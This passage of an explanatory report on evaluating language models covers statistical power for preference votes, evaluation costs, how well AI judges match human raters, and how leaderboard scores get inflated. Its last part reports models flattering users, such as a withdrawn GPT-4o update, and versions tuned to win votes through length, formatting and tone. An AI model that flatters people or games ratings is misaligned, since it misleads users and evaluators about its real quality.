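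The correction assumes that standards have risen equally for every model, and three of the 18 still showed a significant rise afterwards. The charity should also keep the uncorrected marks, because even if caseworkers now expect more from a letter, a mark of 4.1 is still the best record of how satisfied they are in July.

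## How many ratings a ranking needs, and what they cost

Averaging over many ratings reduces the effect of disagreement between raters, but every rating takes someone's time. The number of ratings a study needs depends mainly on how small a gap between models it has to detect.

### Votes between two models

Suppose people choose model A over model B with probability 0.5 + δ, and nobody calls a tie. After n independent votes, the standard error of A's share is about 0.5/√n, as long as the models are fairly close. At the 5% significance level, A's lead counts as real if its share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The share varies by chance, so a true lead of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true lead has to be 0.84 standard errors larger:

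δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives 1.4²/δ², or

n = 1.96/δ²

| Gap in Arena points | Win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 30 | 54.3% | 1,060 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many votes. These votes compare the two models directly, but on Arena most of a model's votes come from battles against other opponents. Detecting a 2-point gap from those battles would take about 474,000 votes per model. The text leaderboard averaged about 43,000 votes per model in November, enough to detect a gap of about 7 points, which was the gap between first and second place.

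Many studies aim for 90% power instead of 80%, which raises the 1.96 in the last formula to 2.63. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, calculates that about 114 observations are enough to detect a 65% win rate at that level. Strong preferences therefore take few ratings to detect. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. Only six pairs had win rates between 40% and 60%, and a typical pair among those six needed about 500 votes. Lee concludes that studies that find no difference have often collected too few votes to show that the models are equally good.

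Lee suggests estimating the gap from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and then calculating how many more to collect. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full study of about 731 votes. But with 50 votes the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 63%. About 160 votes would be enough at 63%, but no number would be enough at 50%, because there would be no gap to detect. A small pilot can show that a gap is huge, but it can't reliably show how many votes a close comparison needs.

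Ties make a study more expensive because it needs more votes. If a model wins 54.3% of the votes that aren't ties, a study needs about 1,180 votes when 10% are ties and about 3,030 when 65% are, as in HUMAINE's question on trust, ethics and safety. Levtsov and Ustalov also found that Bradley–Terry rankings took many more comparisons to settle when ties were common.

### Marks from 1 to 5

The calculation for mean opinion scores is similar. If each of two models gets n independent sessions, and the marks have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the gap between their averages is σ√(2/n). To detect a gap of d with 80% power, each model needs

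n = 15.7σ²/d²

Guo and colleagues don't report the spread of marks in the Human-Centric Evaluation study, so the figures here assume that a session's average mark has a standard deviation of 0.6. With about 150 sessions per model and different raters for each model, the study could detect a gap of 0.19 points between two models.

The same raters used every model on the same task, which makes the comparison more precise because a strict rater lowers the scores of all four models. If raters' marks for two models have a correlation of r, the number of sessions needed is multiplied by 1 − r.

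| Gap in average mark | Sessions per model, different raters | Sessions per model, same raters (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 141 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 565 | 283 |
| 0.01 | 56,500 | 28,300 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the study could detect a gap of 0.14 points. Grok-3's lead over Gemini-2.5 (0.21) and Gemini-2.5's lead over o3-mini (0.18) are both larger than that. But Gemini-2.5 led DeepSeek-R1 by only 0.01, and confirming that lead would take more than 9,000 hours of sessions for each model, even with the same raters throughout.

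### Why the tenth rating from one person counts for less

Both formulas assume independent ratings. Ratings from one person aren't independent, because someone who likes short answers will tend to favour the terser model every time. If k ratings from one person have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. With ρ at 0.2, ten ratings from one person are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of ratings from that person can be worth more than five.

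In the Human-Centric Evaluation study, 82 raters supplied about 150 sessions per model, or nearly two each. If a rater's preference between two models has a correlation of 0.3 from one task to the next, those sessions give about as much information as 120 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gap rises from 0.14 to 0.15. Overlap between ratings is a much bigger problem for HUMAINE's headline figure of 119,890 judgments, because they came from about 24,000 comparisons with five questions each, and each person's answers to the five questions tended to agree.

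Repeating a prompt has the same effect as repeating a rater. If a thousand people choose between two emails about one carpet stain, their votes can show precisely which email people prefer, but not which model writes better emails. Arena mostly avoids this problem because its users write their own prompts. When Lee allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt, the standard errors hardly changed. Lee's check didn't allow for correlation between votes by the same person, but early users averaged fewer than three votes each, so only heavy voters could have affected the errors much.

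The housing charity's planned study has 20 caseworkers judging each model's letters for ten cases. Suppose the gap between two models varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 from case to case and 0.2 from caseworker to caseworker, and that individual judgments add another 0.6. The standard error of the average gap is then

√(0.3²/10 + 0.2²/20 + 0.6²/200) = 0.113

Doubling the number of caseworkers or the number of cases takes twice as many judgments. Doubling the caseworkers lowers the standard error only to 0.104, while doubling the cases lowers it to 0.086, so the charity should add cases first.

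Even a small influence shared by all raters can limit a study's statistical power. If every vote has a correlation of just 0.001 with every other, perhaps because one model's server was slow that week, no number of votes is worth more than 1,000 independent ones. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes, so that study could never reach 90% power.

When a design is too complicated for a formula, researchers can simulate it. They generate simulated votes from assumed differences between the models, rank the models from those votes, and count how often the ranking is correct. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for 24 systems and found that 80 people making 30 comparisons each would produce the correct ranking at least 90% of the time. The study then recruited 106 people. The required number of comparisons would have been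 much higher if the simulation had assumed smaller differences in quality.

### Two votes that changed the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove from a leaderboard to change its top model. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to lose first place to the November 2023 version.

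Trying every possible group of votes would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes, then estimated for each vote how much the gap between two models would change if that vote counted slightly less. They removed the votes with the largest effect in the chosen direction and fitted the scores again. The second fit confirms that the ranking changes, although the shortcut could miss an even smaller group of votes that would also change it.

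Surprising results change scores the most. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning and it loses, its score drops nearly twice as much as it would after a loss to an equal opponent. The November version had lost both of the votes that mattered to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Removing two such losses would raise the score of a model with about 5,000 votes by only about 0.3 Arena points, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost exactly tied. Confirming a lead of 0.3 points would take more than 10 million head-to-head votes. The result is not alarming, because first place in that table meant little to begin with.

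MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, written to separate models on skills such as mathematics and writing. In the version judged by experts, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) before Claude-v1 overtook GPT-4. They suggest that the expert raters and careful questions explain this. The questions may well have helped, but the raters' expertise probably wasn't essential, because the ranking was also fairly robust with AI judges (40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.67%). MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gap between first and second place may have been wider.

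Removing the votes that would change a ranking most is very different from ordinary sampling error. A confidence interval estimates how much the scores would vary if different people had voted, and those changes would partly cancel out because some would help each model. Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials in which they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575. The top model stayed the same in 77 of the trials and, on every other leaderboard they tested, in all 100.

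The worst-case test therefore shows whether a ranking depends on a few unusual votes, which someone can then read. It doesn't show that the ranking would probably change if the vote were repeated. When models with overlapping intervals could share a place, as in Arena's ranks, it took 29 votes instead of two to change which models came first on Chatbot Arena, still only 0.05% of the total.

### What people charge

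HUMAINE paid its participants £9 an hour, and the median session took about 15 minutes, according to Petrova and colleagues. That is £2.25 per comparison, or about £54,000 for roughly 24,000 comparisons, before any platform fees or the cost of running the models.

For that money, each of the 28 models took part in about 1,700 comparisons. This is enough to detect when one typical model beats another about 55% of the time, a gap of 33 Arena points. In November, Arena's first and fifteenth text models were 34 points apart, so a study the size of HUMAINE could only just distinguish them. At £2.25 a vote, a direct test of two models would cost about £2,400 to detect a 30-point gap, £21,000 for a 10-point gap and £530,000 for a 2-point gap.

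Specialists cost much more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by a job board for this kind of work, gives the median hourly pay that platforms advertised on December 4, 2026:

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

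Some of these gaps arise because the platforms hire in different countries. For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, the median across all platforms was $90. Individual offers can be much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. A lab that hires through a platform may also have to pay a fee.

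The Human-Centric Evaluation study's 604 sessions of up to 20 minutes took about 200 hours. At $90 an hour, that would cost about $18,000, or $4,500 per model. With lawyers at $400 an hour, it would cost about $80,000. An expert vote takes less time than a session, but a study needs more votes. If an expert takes four minutes to check two answers, as the graduate students in the Chatbot Arena study did, each vote costs $6 at the $90 rate. Detecting a 10-point gap would then cost $57,000.

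Arena doesn't pay its voters, which is the main reason it can collect millions of votes. Someone still has to pay for the two answers in each battle.

### What machines charge

A quiz costs much less, though the price depends heavily on the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists $75 per million tokens of output for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model writes 5,000 tokens for each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, one run costs about $74 at the Opus price and 40 cents at the Flash price. Ten attempts per question would cost about $740 and $4.

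Tests of agents cost more because each task can take many steps, and the model has to reprocess much of its earlier work. One run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, costs between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. A full run costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for an AI judge.

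The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at tasks from nine tests. That is $1.84 per attempt, not much less than HUMAINE paid for a human comparison. This covered only one attempt per task, and the eight attempts per task that would show how reliably each agent succeeds would cost about $320,000.

Spending more doesn't always produce a better score. On a test of how well agents use websites, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A leaderboard without prices wouldn't show that the second agent cost about a ninth as much.

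So quizzes are still cheaper than human evaluation, but long agent tests are not. Good quiz questions are also expensive to write, but the test's makers pay for them once and can then use them for every model.

### Choosing which models to compare

Researchers can save money by collecting more votes on closely matched models. A vote gives the most information about the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores when the models are evenly matched. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one model's win rate against the other. This is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so a vote on an evenly matched pair gives nearly three times as much information as one at 90%.

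HUMAINE chose its pairs with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each model's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, tested a simpler version in simulations with 1,000 texts instead of models. In every set-up they tried, pairing texts with similar scores gave a more accurate ranking than pairing them at random.

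They also tried dropping the texts at the top and bottom after a few rounds and spending the remaining comparisons on the middle. This cut the number of comparisons from 12,000 to 4,759, and the correlation with the true order fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. A model ranking would need to keep comparing the top models instead, because those are the ones most people care about.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Google Research, that sorts models much as a computer sorts a list of numbers. With 46 models there are 1,035 possible pairs, but a sorting program can skip most of them. If A beats B and B beats C, it may not need to compare A with C.

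For each pair it does compare, the method collects votes until the evidence is strong enough, which it measures with imaginary bets. Suppose the bets on A assume that A wins 60% of the time. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 whenever A wins and by 0.8 whenever A loses. If A is no better than B, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The method runs a second set of bets on B and declares a winner when either stake reaches 20.

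If A's true win rate is 60%, a sequential test takes about 150 votes on average, compared with 196 for a test with a fixed number of votes. It also lets researchers check the result after every vote. With an ordinary significance test, stopping at the first significant result would raise the false alarm rate far above 5%.

The method saves more votes by accepting a higher risk of error for pairs that are nearly tied. An AI model also predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, so that people vote on those more often. A correction keeps the result representative of the original mix of prompts. Selecting prompts this way took fewer votes than selecting them at random in only 57% to 59% of trials.

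The researchers tested the whole method by replaying existing votes. On Arena data, it used 9.7% of the votes, and its ranking agreed with 61.0% of people's preferences, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking based on all the votes and 50% for a random order. On two other datasets, it used 6.8% and 21.8% of the votes and lost at most half a percentage point of agreement.

These savings come mostly from comparisons that matter less. Putting two models in the wrong order barely lowers the agreement figure if people prefer one of them only 51% of the time. A lab that wants to know which of two nearly tied models people prefer still needs thousands of votes. Lee shows that choosing prompts cleverly can't reduce that number much when the preference is spread thinly across many kinds of prompt, as it usually was in the Arena votes.

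### Shorter tests

Quizzes can shrink even more than voting studies. The tinyBenchmarks project cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 while keeping the error in the estimated score to about 2%. It used earlier models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, then picked a small set to represent the rest. A random set of 100 questions would have a standard error of 4 points for a model that scores 80%. Researchers also cut the computation needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking.

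Gan and colleagues found much the same for audio models. Scores from 50 examples, 0.3% of the full set, had a correlation above 0.93 with the full results across 18 models. The short version matched people's ratings of voice assistants as well as the full one did. A developer who checks a model every day could use the short version most of the time.

But neither result shows that a short test can rank the leading models correctly. The questions were chosen based on how past models behaved, so a new model with different strengths could do unusually well or badly on those 100 questions. Running the short test on all models first, then the full test only on the leading ones, avoids most of this risk and still saves most of the money.

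Agent tests are harder to shorten. Keeping only the tasks that past agents completed 30% to 70% of the time preserves the ranking but cuts the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task is still long and expensive to run, and the same agent may succeed on one try and fail on the next.

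## Can AI judges replace human raters?

HUMAINE paid £2.25 for each human comparison. A 500-token verdict from an AI judge costs about 4 cents in output, even at the price of Claude Opus 4.1. If AI judges gave the same verdicts as people, they could replace human raters for little more than the cost of a quiz benchmark.

### How an AI judge works

Most AI judges still follow the pattern that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested on GPT-4 and two other models. The judge receives a user's question, two answers, and instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth while ignoring the answers' order, their length and the models' names. It writes a short explanation and ends with a machine-readable code for the first answer, the second or a tie. In another version, the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10.

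Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers didn't work. The researchers generated two similar answers to each question and showed them to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. They therefore ran each comparison twice, counting a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions, including some it could solve when asked separately. On ten questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, it made this mistake 14 times out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the mistakes to 6, but it often copied an error from the answers it was judging. The mistakes fell to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate conversation and put that solution in the judge's prompt.

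### Is the judge as good as another person?

To validate a judge, researchers give it answers that people have already judged and count how often the verdicts match. For MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to the 80 questions. These are the results for the first answer in each conversation:

| | Ties left out | Ties included |
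|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The left-hand column, which people usually quote, excludes about a third of the comparisons, those where the person called a tie, GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. The published figures imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed in only about a third of these excluded comparisons. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for the closest pairs to close to 100% for the most unequal.

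GPT-4 agreed with people more often (85%) than people agreed with each other (81%), but this does not mean that it judged better than a person. If each person sides with the majority 89.4% of the time, two people agree on 81% of comparisons (0.894² + 0.106²), while a judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with each person 89.4% of the time. A judge could therefore reach up to 89% agreement, depending on how evenly the disagreements are spread across questions.

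When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably missed a flaw that GPT-4 pointed out. Others may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two reasons.

Newer studies still make uneven comparisons. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts' scores, which the paper treats as comparable. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier to match. A third expert who agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 (0.56/√0.78) with their average. The AI judges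 may therefore be slightly worse than a person, though with only 50 proposals, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from 0.37 to 0.75, which includes 0.63.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring both four AI judges and each human reviewer against a human panel's view of 70 proposals. Researchers have to leave a reviewer's own scores out of the panel's average, because otherwise those scores would be compared partly with themselves.

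### Guessing how a session felt

In the Human-Centric Evaluation study, Guo and colleagues tested whether ten AI models could predict how human raters had felt about their 20-minute sessions. Each model received the full session logs and the raters' criteria, and had to predict whether each mark was low, medium or high. GPT-5.2 did best, with 51.5% of marks in the right category, compared with 42.4% for GPT-4o and 32.2% for Gemma 3 27B, the weakest model. The researchers concluded that human evaluation remains essential.

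Random guessing would get 33% right, but that may be too low a baseline. If half of the marks were high, a judge that answered "high" every time would score 50%. Guo and colleagues don't report how many marks fell into each category.

They also don't report how well a person would do at the same task. Suppose the categories are equal in size and two people's marks for the same session correlate at 0.5, a little below the figure for the experts in *IdeaScientist*. They would then choose the same category only about 49% of the time. GPT-5.2's score could be as good as a person's or much worse.

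The log also leaves out some of what the raters were marking, such as how long someone waited for a reply and how hard they worked to get a useful one. Guo and colleagues blame the poor results on the models' lack of interaction experience and sense of time. But GPT-5.2 did best at predicting marks for speed of response (57.6%) and worst at predicting marks for the reliability of the information (34.0%), which should be easier to judge from the log. Most marks for speed may have fallen into one category, making them easy to guess. Raters may not have been able to check the facts either, in which case their marks for reliability would have had little to do with what the model wrote.

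A second group of people with the same training could read the logs and make the same predictions. If they also scored about 50%, the logs would lack the information needed to predict well, and a better judge wouldn't help much. If they scored 70%, the AI judges would be missing something that people can see in the text.

### The task matters more than the scale

The January 2026 study *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the average marks of 12 graduate students with those of six AI models on 150 items. Each student and model marked every item on three scales. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100 and 0.805 from 0 to 10.

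The differences between kinds of item were much larger:

| What people and models marked, from 0 to 5 | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How similar two sentences are in meaning | 0.905 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 |
| Whether a text is toxic | 0.862 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 |
| Answers to MT-bench questions | 0.517 |

The overall figure of 0.853 is therefore a poor guide to how well AI judges rate open-ended answers, which is what most people want them to do. Agreement on MT-bench answers was highest (0.570) on the scale from 0 to 10, which had the lowest agreement overall. That could be chance, since there were only 25 items of each kind, but it is a reason to test the scale on the task it will be used for.

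The low figure for MT-bench is partly due to the answers being similar in quality. The average AI mark was 0.43 points from the average human mark, closer than for sentence similarity (0.51). But the AI judges also disagreed with one another. Their average mark for MT-bench answers had a reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the students' average mark. Some of that gap comes from averaging six judges instead of twelve, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, twelve AI judges would reach only about 0.77.

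The choice of judge also mattered more than the scale. With the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the students was 0.816, and a small Mistral model's was 0.596.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found the same unevenness in older models. The paper introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments, and tested 11 models on it. Each model's agreement with people varied widely from one dataset to another. Today's judges are much stronger, but a good result on one task is still weak evidence of how a judge will do on another.

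### Judging research ideas

Two studies of current models reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether AI can judge research ideas. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including importance and novelty. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with them was 0.59. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, the quality on which the experts agreed least.

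All 72 ideas came from systems running on Astra, so the comparison couldn't show whether Astra favours its own ideas over another model's. In Epoch AI's tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

The less favourable study is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Ten researchers each scored AI safety research proposals alone, from a set of 135 written by Claude Opus 4.6, then revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale, with strong confidence, and the AI judge has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

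Researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussions rated the same proposal as better an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

Even Fable 5's result could be luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if 19 people each flipped a coin for all 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it put more effort into reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability. The rise was the same size when the model scored proposals one at a time. But the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs, and the researchers warn that this limits what such comparisons can show.

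If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.59 corresponds to ordering about 70% of pairs correctly. The pairs in *TASTE* should have been easier to order, because it kept only those with a large gap in one researcher's scores. The two studies' results probably differ partly because the ideas in *InsightPro* came from six systems, some much better than others, while the *TASTE* proposals all came from one system that had already filtered out its weaker ideas.

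The human raters in *TASTE* also often disagreed. Before the discussions and the filtering, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time. In recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how the research would turn out and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, which are questions without one correct answer for an AI judge to learn.

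Baig and colleagues did find one mistake on the models' part. Both people and models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. This is a good objection to treating the result as a measure of careful research judgment, but it matters less to a lab that wants a quick first opinion on hundreds of proposals.

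### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Researchers can combine AI judges with human raters. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses a small number of human comparisons to correct a large number of AI ones.

Suppose an AI judge compares answers from models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A 62% of the time. Researchers then draw 400 more prompts at random from the same source and have both the judge and people compare the models' answers.

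| | AI judge picks A | AI judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 190 | 30 |
| People pick B | 54 | 126 |

On these 400 prompts, the judge picks A 61% of the time and people pick A 55% of the time. The judge overstates A's share by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6, or 56%.

The standard error has one part from the correction and one from the 10,000 AI verdicts. The judge and the people disagree on 84 of the 400 prompts, so the average squared difference between them is 0.21. Subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.06², leaves a variance of 0.206. The variance of the AI verdicts is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. The standard error is then

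√(0.206/400 + 0.236/10,000) = 0.023

| Method | A's share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 62% | 61.0% to 63.0% |
| People alone | 55% | 50.1% to 59.9% |
| AI judge, corrected | 56% | 51.4% to 60.6% |

The AI judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number, and collecting another million AI verdicts would narrow it further without correcting the error. The corrected interval reflects human preferences, but it is only slightly narrower than the interval from human votes alone. Adding the 10,000 AI verdicts to 400 human votes gives about the same precision as 460 human votes.

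A refinement gives the AI verdicts less weight when they correlate poorly with people's choices. In this example the best weight is about 0.56, which makes the 400 votes as informative as about 590. With unlimited AI verdicts and the best weight, the number of human votes needed falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here r is 0.57, so the judge can replace at most a third of the votes, even though it agrees with people 79% of the time. To replace nine votes in ten, r would have to be 0.95.

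To rank many models, Chatzi and colleagues correct each model's win rate in this way and estimate the joint uncertainty in all the corrected rates. Each model then gets a range of possible ranks instead of a single rank. If two models' corrected win rates are too close to separate, their ranges overlap, even if the AI judge confidently ranked one above the other.

The sample of human ratings used to correct an AI judge has to include the models being ranked. If the judge overrates model A by 6 points because it scores long answers too highly, subtracting 6 points will be the wrong correction for a new model that writes short ones.

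### Where AI judges can take over

The evidence for replacing human raters is strongest when the AI judge has a correct answer to check against. In the answer-matching experiments, even a small model could mark reliably when given the stored answer. Without that answer, a judge needs to know the subject, which is why Remeli and Hardt's small judge did poorly on obscure factual questions.

AI judges can also do rough sorting. A developer with ten versions of a model can use one to discard the five worst, because judges and people nearly always agree about large differences. The developer still needs people to vote on which of the best two they prefer and to report how satisfied they were after a session. *TASTE* gives little reason to trust an AI judge alone for expert judgments about which research to pursue.

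The housing charity could divide the work in the same way. An AI judge could check every letter against the case file for the right deadline, sum and law, and a lawyer could recheck a random sample. Caseworkers and tenants would still judge whether a letter was clear and suitably firm. If the charity wanted an AI judge to help with that too, it could have two independent groups of caseworkers mark the same 100 letters, then check whether the judge agreed with each group as closely as the groups agreed with each other. It would need to repeat this check for each new model and whenever the judge changed.

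## Which scores are easier to inflate?

A high ranking attracts customers and investors, so developers have good reason to aim for one. Reiter (2025), a specialist in text generation, thinks that complex evaluations such as Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench predict real usefulness better than multiple-choice tests but are probably easier to game. The second claim is debatable, because a developer who has a quiz's answer key can train a model to score nearly 100%, whereas nobody can train on votes that people haven't cast. But training on the key is cheating, and new questions can expose it. Making a model's answers longer and friendlier to win votes breaks no rule, and it may be impossible to prove that the model hasn't improved.

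### Answers that please without being better

Confident wording can hide mistakes from human raters. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write some answers more assertively than others and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The tone affected how many factual errors the workers reported, and they overestimated the accuracy of assertive answers.

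Flattery can also raise ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to agree with people and praise them. By OpenAI's account, users in small trials had liked the new version, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The training had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way, which OpenAI thinks weakened its safeguards against flattery.

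### Taking length and formatting out of the score

Arena corrects for some of these effects with style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced in *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula predicts a vote from the gap between two models' scores. Style control adds four terms, for differences in the answers' length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases:

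log odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each β measures how strongly that feature is linked to votes. A program estimates the βs and the models' scores together. It can separate the effect of length from a model's score because the same model writes some long answers and some short ones. If Fir beats Hazel more often when Fir's answer is longer, the β for length will be positive. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Arena made style control the default in 2025.

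Suppose model A's answers average 400 words and model B's average 200. Dividing the difference by the total gives an x of 200/600, or 0.33. If A wins 58% of the votes, its log odds are 0.32, a lead of 56 Arena points. With an invented β of 0.6, length accounts for 0.20 of the log odds. The remaining 0.12 is a lead of 21 points, so the formula predicts that A would win 53% of votes if both models wrote equally long answers.

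This correction can remove too much. An email to a landlord that gives the legal deadline for returning a deposit is longer than one that leaves it out, and style control would attribute part of the longer email's appeal to its length. The correction can also remove too little. It covers only features that a program counts, so a confident tone or a compliment to the user still raises the score. Each β is also an average, so it will be wrong for users who want more or less detail than most.

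### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of the Maverick model, tuned for voters, ranked 2nd on the site, then called LMArena. The standard version that Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In more than 2,000 battles that LMArena published, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

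Meta's launch announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have missed those words and assumed that the score belonged to the model Meta was releasing. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces both statements.

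Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from 2nd to 5th, so those features probably explain just a small part of its lead over the standard version. Tone may explain more, and the two versions may also have differed in ability. The ranks exaggerate the gap somewhat, because many models in between had similar scores.

LMArena changed its rules after this. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score before a model's full public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. LMArena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

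### Testing many versions and releasing one

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before launching Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. The team collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 10 private models to Google and none to academic labs. These counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its maker and the researchers couldn't identify the makers of 14 others. Meta's total may also have been unusually high because the period came just before a major launch.

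A company that tests many versions can release the one with the highest score, and part of that score will be luck. Suppose all the versions are identical and each receives 3,000 votes. The standard error of each score is about 347/√3,000, or 6.3 Arena points. On average, the highest score will exceed the true one by 0.56 standard errors (about 4 points) with two versions, 1.54 (10 points) with ten, 2.00 (13 points) with 27 and 2.25 (14 points) with 50.

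In practice, voters will like some versions more than others. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. About 91% (20²/21²) of the gain from picking the highest score would then remain if new voters scored that version.

| Versions tested | Average gain, identical versions (all luck) | Average gain, differing versions | Part of that gain due to luck |
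|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

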